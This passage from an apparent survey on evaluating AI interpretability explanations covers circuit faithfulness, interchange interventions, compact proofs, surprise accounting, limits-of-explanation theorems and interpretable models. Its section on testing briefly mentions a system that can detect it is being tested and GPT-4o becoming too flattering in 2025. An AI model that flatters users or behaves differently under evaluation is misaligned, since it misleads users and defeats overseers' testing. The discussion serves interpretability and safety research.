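A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why faithfulness is not enough. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the same true-or-false input, and the output is "A or B". A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Neither circuit can be made smaller, so preferring smaller circuits does not settle which is right. But if a researcher knocks out A in the whole system, the output stays the same because B still works, whereas the circuit containing only A stops working and so fails the completeness test.

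The faithfulness gap for the GPT-2 circuit was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed performance by only about 1%. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads that do the same job. But when they searched for bad cases, they found one with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score, F(M).

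A simpler circuit built for comparison had a faithfulness gap of only about 0.1, yet testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit and missed parts that the model uses.

Later researchers have kept these criteria but disagree about how to calculate them. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) criticises the usual calculations of faithfulness and completeness. It tests directly whether a circuit can perform the task alone, and measures completeness by how well the rest of the network performs. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. This counts against the circuit under Wang and colleagues' formula, which uses the size of the difference in performance regardless of which did better.

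Another weakness is that a circuit may agree with the model on the test inputs and differ on slightly altered ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find circuits with a guarantee that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z in a continuous region around the test inputs, where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the full network and δ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate. The guarantee is much stronger than a test on a sample, but it says nothing about inputs outside the region.

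### Interchange interventions

Disabling parts of a network can show that they matter without showing which algorithm they carry out. To investigate the algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, taking an internal value from one run of the network and inserting it into another.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes a subtotal of the first two and then adds the third. She chooses a base input (1, 2, 3) and a source input (4, 5, 6). In her proposed algorithm, she replaces the base subtotal, 3, with the source subtotal, 9, and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. She then runs the network on the source input, records the activity where she thinks the network holds the subtotal, and inserts that activity into the run on the base input. If the network outputs 12, the activity there behaves like the subtotal. If it still outputs 6, her hypothesis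 is wrong, at least about where the subtotal is held.

Repeating this over many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

Here n is the number of pairs, N(b, s) and A(b, s) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after a swap from source s into base b, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

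A network can give all the right answers without computing them quite as a proposed algorithm does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two true-or-false inputs and is correct on all four combinations. The proposed algorithm had two internal variables, and each allowed 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for a total of 32 swaps. The network disagreed with the algorithm on six of these, so it scored 81.25%.

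In larger networks, a single value such as a subtotal may be spread over many neurons that also hold other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the network's internal coordinates so that a direction across many neurons can represent the value, makes the swap, and then rotates the coordinates back. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this kind of intervention to Alpaca, a language model.

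*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory that gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm. The theory does not specify which swaps to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes. In the addition example, if the base and source inputs always had the same subtotal, the score could be perfect wherever the researcher made the swap. A reported accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which input pairs the researchers chose.

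### A catalogue of measures

There are many more measures. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed an original measure or a variant of one. They counted only measures that a computer can calculate, and so left out studies with human users. The total came to more than 400 measures, which they combined into 41 groups. They sort the groups by the quality that each measures:

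- Parsimony: the explanation is concise.
- Plausibility: it fits human expectations.
- Coverage: the method can explain every case.
- Fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeating the method gives a stable result.
- Efficiency: the method is quick and widely applicable.

They also sort the groups by the kind of explanation (attributions, concepts, examples, simpler substitute models or natural language) and by how much a measure interferes with the model. A program can measure the length of an explanation without using the model. Deletion curves require changes to the input, and other measures require researchers to retrain the model or randomise its weights. The most demanding measures require a test case built so that the right explanation is known in advance, such as an artificial dataset where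 only one patch of each picture determines the label.

Researchers have concentrated on fidelity, which 18 of the 41 groups measure directly. Only two groups measure coverage and one measures efficiency. Tests on data with a known right explanation appear in 119 sources, while eight groups have only one source each. Only two groups have direct support in the literature for explanations in natural language, the kind that language models give.

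The review answers the complaint that nobody can measure the parts of explainability, but a formula does not necessarily measure what its name suggests. Dembinsky and colleagues excluded four measures, in some cases because they considered the measure conceptually flawed. They also found that few measures have a clear threshold for a good explanation. A deletion score of 0.25 is better than 0.525 on the same photograph, but neither score shows whether a doctor should rely on the map. Measures of the same quality can also conflict, so the result can depend on which one is used.

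### What an explanation can be faithful to

Critics of these scores sometimes suspect that there is no fact about a network's reasoning for an explanation to match. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply by distinguishing behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which the intermediate steps also match.

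Two programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to 4 illustrate the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. The first keeps a running total, which goes through 1, 3, 6 and 10. The second multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves it to get 10. The programs always give the same answer, so a description of the second is behaviourally faithful to the first. It is not explanatorily faithful, because the first program never computes 20.

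Under this definition, an explanation E of a network M is explanatorily faithful on data D to the extent that the values sᵢ that E predicts at each layer i match the values xᵢ that M computes there. The target is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ur-explanation, an ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their belief that such a target exists on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that because networks make accurate predictions on new data, the networks' internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the values at every layer, and those values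 behave as expected when she intervenes on them, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the network's own process.

This is a good argument that explanations of a network can be right or wrong, but it is less convincing support for their further conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. A network's success might show that it has learned something real, but several descriptions at different levels of detail could all be correct. They come close to saying this themselves when they discuss the limits of interpretability. They endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. A coastline has a definite length once someone fixes the length of the ruler, and explanatory faithfulness seems to be similarly well defined once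 someone fixes the data, the precision and the metric.

Even then, faithfulness cannot be the whole score, because a full record of a network's arithmetic would get top marks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a score that also takes complexity into account:

score(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small edit raises the score that combines them. But complexity could mean the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that these measures may rank explanations differently and regard the choice between them as an open question.

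### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the length of a proof to measure how well researchers understand a network. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had only one layer and one attention head. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the possible sequences right. By studying the weights, the researchers found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

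A proof, in this work, is mainly a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a figure b such that

b ≤ true accuracy

The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A researcher who knows how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design answers correctly on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it also answers correctly on more complicated ones. But the proof must allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out.

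Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for constructing proofs. Averages for four of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use all of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last comparison uses the fact that some quantities in the network barely vary, and it doubles the guarantee with a proof of about the same length. The researchers also found that the accuracy of the explanation mattered. Proofs that assume the attention pattern depends only on the size of the numbers gave better guarantees for networks where this was closer to true.

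The method scores an explanation with two numbers, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees, so someone may still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% exists partly because the explanation is incomplete and partly because the proof has to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way, even if they almost never do. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately. The errors were small in practice, but the worst case was so bad that the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A poor guarantee may therefore reflect the strictness of proof more than a lack of understanding.

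Later work has extended the method, though not yet to large models. The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe were of networks trained on group operations, a kind of generalised arithmetic. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of such networks has since produced a better guarantee with a proof of the same length, which is the kind of comparison the two teams had lacked.

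The same paper outlines how, in principle, researchers could build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that looks for features shared between a network's layers. The proof carries an error from each layer to the next, multiplying it by a factor that depends on how strongly the layer can amplify small differences. If the factor were 2 at each of ten layers, an early error could grow about a thousandfold in the worst case.

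### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, funded the work on compact proofs but does not expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a less strict kind of argument. A heuristic explanation assumes no pattern unless someone has pointed one out, and it produces a best guess instead of a guarantee. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but one in ten is the natural estimate if the digits have no special pattern. The estimate can change if someone finds one.

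For the networks that pick the largest number, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs did, but these estimates come without a guarantee.

To score these explanations, ARC counts bits of surprise. In information theory, an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The score is a sum:

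total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of coincidences it relies on. A lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 256 possible combinations, and without an explanation each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and cuts the surprise of each output to about 0.415 bits, so the total falls to about 107.25 bits.

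Someone might then notice that the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow matching patterns. Stating this adds 15 bits to the explanation and reduces the surprise by only slightly more, leaving a total of about 107.17 bits. But it prepares for the discovery that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Stating that adds seven more bits and shows that the two halves always give opposite answers. One of them must therefore be TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total falls to 23 bits.

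This measure has an advantage over compact proofs because both parts are in the same unit, so the result is a single figure. It also suggests when a table of a network's answers can count as an explanation. The table is worse than any account with a lower total, but ARC accepts it if there is no such account, as might happen when a network has memorised facts.

In this example the starting assumption is clear, because ARC treats the gates as randomly placed. For a trained network it is much less obvious what counts as a coincidence, and different assumptions would give different totals.

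ARC is still pursuing mechanistic explanations of networks. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director says the aim is to use them to detect and correct misaligned behaviour. According to *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of the research programme, the current target is to make predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from running it on samples. This target concerns how useful an explanation is for prediction, which is easier to check than the explanation's total surprise.

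### The price of a single figure

A similar score from statistics, the two-part description length, makes it easier to see what a single figure assumes. It adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections that someone would need to recover the data exactly. For n yes-or-no outputs and a rule that is wrong a fraction ε of the time, the total is approximately

L(rule) + n × [ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε))]

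where L(rule) is the length of the rule in bits. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, which cost 1,000 bits if they are unexplained. One candidate explanation is a 40-bit rule that is right 95% of the time, and another is a 500-bit rule that is right 99.9% of the time:

| | Rule | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Short rule, 95% right | 40 | about 286 | about 326 |
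| Long rule, 99.9% right | 500 | about 11 | about 511 |

The short rule scores better, although it gets 50 outputs wrong and the long rule gets only one wrong. This is because the score sets a fixed trade-off between brevity and accuracy, in which each extra bit of rule has to remove at least one bit of corrections. The long rule is 460 bits longer but needs only 275 fewer bits of corrections.

The right rate depends on the purpose, as it did when the bank weighed faithfulness against comprehension. The score treats every error alike, so a safety engineer might reject this rate, especially if the 50 errors included every case in which the model does something dangerous. If she gave each bit of the rule half as much weight, the long rule would score better.

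The ranking also depends on the number of outputs, even though the rules and their faithfulness stay the same. A rule has to be written down only once, but corrections add up as the number of outputs grows. With more than about 1,670 outputs, the long rule has the lower total. For 10,000 outputs, the totals are about 2,904 bits for the short rule and 614 for the long one.

A rule's length also depends on the language it is written in. Suppose 300 of the long rule's 500 bits define a concept, such as the outline of a hull, in terms of pixels. In a language that already had a ten-bit word for that outline, the rule would take 210 bits and its total would be about 221, well below the short rule's 326. Mathematicians have shown that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator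 between the two. That amount hardly matters for enormous datasets, but it could easily exceed the 185 bits between the two rules' original totals.

When the explanation is for people, the language includes what they already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by measuring an explanation's length relative to a background theory. A cardiologist can understand "atrial fibrillation" as a single term, while her patient may need a paragraph of explanation.

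## The view that large networks have no short and true explanation

Researchers can use a score to rank the explanations they have found, but a good one may not exist. Some researchers think that large networks have no explanation that is both short and true. They argue that if a task has no short description, neither does a network that performs it accurately, because a short and complete description of the network would also be a short description of how to do the task. Any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must then leave something out.

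### Tasks that resist compression

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate the argument with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that Go needs an enormous number of rules and that these are "heavy tailed", meaning that the rules left out of any short list still matter a good deal. For example, if a player who knew the best k rules misjudged a fraction 1/√k of positions, 100 rules would reduce the error rate to 10%, but reducing it to 1% would take 10,000.

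Lillicrap and Kording expect everyday knowledge to be even harder to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily shrink networks that classify photographs below about 100,000 parameters, which is still far too many for a person to make sense of.

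The code that defines and trains such a network can be under 100 lines long. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, the best way to understand networks is through how they learn, and they recommend that neuroscientists study learning in brains for the same reason. They think researchers may eventually understand trained networks, or may prove that such understanding is impossible.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay

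In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument against attempts to find the computations inside networks. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain their own choices either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked that "we know more than we can tell", and a driver who picks one of two similar parking spaces often can't say why.

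Their central argument is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, probably can't capture the model's behaviour. If it could, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They cite a 2018 interview in which the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

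Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model by describing only its main features. They object that this leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where many of the risks lie. They also call the field's returns so far "roughly nonexistent". In one example, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter language model that seemed to perform one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

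The comparison of file sizes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a file of weights can contain a lot of redundancy. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Also, few people want a paragraph that explains the whole model. An engineer might want to know why it gets dates wrong in one kind of document, and that answer could be short even for a large model.

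Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer, but it also applies to representation engineering, the approach they prefer. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This also describes a model by its main features. They therefore oppose explanation that starts from a model's smallest parts, and favour starting from general traits.

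In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) argues that no full explanation of a language model can exist. Cheng reasons that people could write such an explanation as a set of readable rules, which would be an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But history shows only that handwritten rules were weaker. The expert system MYCIN had far fewer rules than a large team with modern computers could extract from a network, and nobody knows how well a much larger set would do. Even if no full explanation exists, the valuable capabilities need not be exactly the unexplained ones. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are useful for science and safety.

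### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts the argument in mathematical form. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function:

K(g) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = g(x) for every input x }

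Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a fixed general-purpose computer. The complexity gap theorem is:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of computer. To prove it, suppose that g agreed with f on every input. They would then be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could therefore be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

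The theorem is true, but it follows almost immediately from the definition and would apply equally to other complex objects, such as a tax code. It also concerns length rather than how hard something is to understand. A network whose billion weights come from a short random-number program has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but it would be no easier to understand.

#### How much error, and where

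The theorem only guarantees a mistake on at least one input. With 256 levels for each colour value, there are about 10^7398 possible pictures of the size CIFAR-10 uses. An explanation of a classifier could be right about all of them except one pattern of coloured static that no camera will ever produce, and the theorem would still hold.

Rao distinguishes two ways of measuring error:

- Expected error: the average of d(f(x), g(x)) over the inputs that occur in practice.
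- Worst-case error: the largest value of d(f(x), g(x)) over all inputs.

The distance d measures how far apart two outputs are. For labels, it can be 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. An explanation that is wrong about one photograph in a million then has an expected error of 0.000001 and a worst-case error of 1. If that photograph never occurs, the expected error is zero. The theorem implies that the worst-case error must reach 1, but the expected error can still be tiny.

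Some functions cannot be explained briefly without large errors. Rao considers a random function that assigns yes or no to every string of n bits, and argues that any explanation appreciably shorter than the full list of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the strings. This claim is too strong, since an explanation that listed 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about 20%. The proof does work for explanations shorter than about 18% of the full list. But trained networks are not random functions, since no network could label new photographs correctly if the labels were random.

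Explaining a function over one region of inputs can also be much easier than explaining it over all of them. Suppose a function's output changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between inputs, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. A single number is then a good enough explanation within a distance of 0.05 from any given input. To cover every input, Rao divides the space into small cells and gives a number for each, which takes 225 cells for two input variables and about 10^15 for ten. A function with more structure may need far fewer cells, but the contrast explains why one decision can have a short explanation even when the whole model does not.

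Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error. That is right if "negligible" refers to the worst case over all inputs. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act allows a person to ask for the main reasons for one decision, which is a much weaker requirement.

#### A theorem about performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the difficulty of the task and the model's performance. They prove that a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all go together. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their inequality is

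E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ(X)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

where E is an average over inputs X and their right outputs Y. Q(Y|X) is the probability that the model gives to the right output, so the first term is small when the model is good. The length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on X is ℓ(X), and C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. When the right outputs are complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long.

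However, the required length is small. A program can always produce an output by listing it, so C(Y|X) is never much larger than the output. The required length is therefore at most a few bits for a classifier with ten labels, and not much more than 300 words for a chatbot's 300-word answer. A complete account of a language model would surely be far longer, but the inequality does not prove this.

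Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. They also point out that their result covers only completely faithful explanations. It remains an open question how short a 99% faithful explanation could be.

### Leaving detail out

Every scientific explanation of a complex system leaves something out. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says that neuroscientists want a simplified story that omits many specifics of brain activity. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) suggests that image networks may have simplified descriptions too. Only certain sets of weights work well, and researchers might be able to find the properties those sets share.

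The usual example is a gas, which temperature and pressure describe well without any record of its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. This is a good objection to the comparison with gases, but biologists' explanations also leave out detail, even though the parts they study are not interchangeable. Describing the heart as a pump omits nearly all its chemistry, yet it explains why a leaking valve makes a patient breathless. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend that AI researchers borrow the life sciences' strategies for finding out how a system's parts work together.

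Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, makes a similar comparison in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He takes the sceptics' doubts as a reason to look for better methods. People built these networks only in a limited sense, since engineers wrote the training code but did not choose the weights. Still, the argument from complexity does not show that networks are harder to explain than cells.

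Potts also rejects the charge that interpretability has led to no improvements. He says that in 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads, parts of language models that help continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of network. These examples directly counter Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim about returns because engineers found the partial explanations useful, but they don't show that anyone has explained a large model as a whole.

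Whether an omission matters depends partly on who chooses the inputs. For a recommendation system used by ordinary customers, an explanation that fails on one case in a million may be good enough. But someone trying to misuse a language model will search for that case. Safety therefore often depends on worst-case error, and the argument from complexity still largely holds for that kind of error.

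### Relying on tests

One practical conclusion is to stop asking for explanations and rely on testing. There is precedent for this in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible medical theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers had hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them developed more cancer than those who did not.

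On this view, a hospital should approve an AI system for a specific task at which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific condition. By that standard, the pneumonia model was accurate at predicting deaths under normal care, and the danger came from using it for a different task, deciding who needed urgent treatment. This explanation is fair, but the approach works only if someone notices that the two tasks differ.

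Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths, and some critics have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box (a model whose workings people can't follow). This can affect results if doctors follow the interpretable system more often. In an invented example, doctors alone are right 85% of the time, a black box is right 94% of the time but only half of doctors follow it, and an interpretable system is right 91% of the time and nine in ten follow it. The black box then leads to the right decision in 89.5% of cases and the interpretable system in 90.4%, though better training for doctors might reverse the result.

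Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also want experts to verify and certify systems instead of explaining black boxes after training. They argue that a completely faithful substitute for a black box would equal the original, so the original would not be a black box. They conclude that post-hoc explanations must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their argument has the same weakness as the complexity gap theorem, because an explanation can be accurate about the matter in question without being completely faithful.

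Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if users are looking for weaknesses or the system can detect that it is being tested.

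Potts accepts much of the case for testing. He says most gains in safety so far seem to have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o model became too flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Nobody is publicly known to have used a circuit to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

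### Using models that people can read

The other practical conclusion is to avoid black boxes when the stakes are high. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes afterwards perpetuates bad practice, and that designers should build models people can understand from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

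This would be expensive advice if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that for many problems they are not. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls the collection of these models the Rashomon set. In symbols,

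R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the loss, f* is a reference model such as the best one, and ε is the extra loss that people will accept. If R is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, the main one being that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones. Every good complicated model then has a simple neighbour that is almost as good.

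Noise helps to make the set of near-best models large. If a person's future health depends on things that no record contains, even the best model might be right only 70% of the time. On 1,000 test cases, chance alone would typically move its score by about 1.4 percentage points, so models that differ by a point are hard to tell apart. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler models, because complicated ones fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains that within a simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best score.

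Rudin saw this while predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using electrical records dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear model. The power company's engineers could understand the simple model, so they were able to point out problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions.

Her idea of a simple model is broader than a linear formula. It includes small decision trees that modern computers have optimised, and generalised additive models, which have the form

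score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each input has its own curve, which a person can inspect on a graph. In a model of reoffending, the predicted risk could fall with age and then level off, which a straight line could not represent. Caruana and colleagues used an extended version, with terms for pairs of inputs, on the pneumonia data. Doctors could see the effect of asthma on its own graph and set that effect to zero.

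#### Evidence from tables of data

The evidence mostly supports Rudin for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a property, but with clear exceptions. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, scoring them from 0 to 1. The better of a linear model and a decision tree scored only 0.015 below the best black box on one dataset, but 0.19 below it on another. The paper's own neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable, reduced the largest shortfall to 0.064.

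Additive models have trouble when inputs matter mainly in combination, as when two drugs are safe separately but dangerous together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds them competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, but less accurate when complicated interactions between inputs matter most. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that additive models built from neural networks often do worse than XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

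*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including one readable additive model, the explainable boosting machine, on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The best results came from combining several different models, which are harder to read together than alone. This does not by itself refute Rudin, because the main ranking counts how often one model beats another, and a model can win often by tiny margins. Whether the margin is worth the loss of readability depends on the decision the model is used for.

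People who choose a readable model still have to decide which kind. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas usually did best. For choosing between two classes, no method was consistently better than the others, and the properties of a dataset were little help in predicting which would do best.

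When a Rashomon set is large, two readable models in it can be equally accurate but use different inputs, so they may give a refused borrower different reasons. Each explanation is faithful to its own model but may not identify what causes people to default. Breiman made this point against statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a description of nature.

#### Images and language

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so the set of equally good models may be much smaller for such a problem. She accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate both vision and language. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives some examples of vision networks that work by comparing images with past cases and are as accurate as unconstrained networks, so readability and accuracy do not always conflict in vision either.

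No readable equivalent is known for language models. Rudin's simple models fit on an index card, and nobody has written anything close to that size that can hold a general conversation or summarise a patient's notes. A hospital can sometimes divide the work, so that a language model extracts facts such as the patient's age and smoking history from the notes and a readable scorecard uses them to estimate the risk. Nobody could fully explain how the language model extracted the facts, but a nurse could check each one against the notes before anyone acted on the score.

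## Do measures of explanation quality agree with each other and with what people learn?

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone who has missed a payment or has large debts. Each of its two inputs is 1 if that problem is present, and the model outputs 1, a refusal, if at least one input is 1. If an applicant has both problems, how much did the missed payment contribute to her refusal?

One way to measure how much the missed payment contributed to the refusal is to remove it. The model still refuses the applicant because of her debts, so the missed payment scores 0. The debts also score 0, because the missed payment alone is enough for a refusal. Another way is to start with an applicant who has neither problem and add the missed payment. The output changes from 0 (approve) to 1 (refuse), so the missed payment scores 1, and so would the debts. The Shapley value, which comes from game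 theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each makes. The missed payment changes the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so it scores one half, and so do the debts.

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. The 0 means clearing the missed payment alone would not have got her the loan. The 1 means the missed payment was enough for a refusal. The one half is the missed payment's share of the refusal, and the two shares add up to 1.

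A share can also hide what the applicant most needs to know. Compare this model with one that refuses only people who have both problems:

| | Remove one input | Add one input to none | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses if either problem is present | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refuses only if both are present | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both models, but she would have to fix both problems to get the loan under the first model, while fixing either one would be enough under the second.

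### When explanation methods conflict

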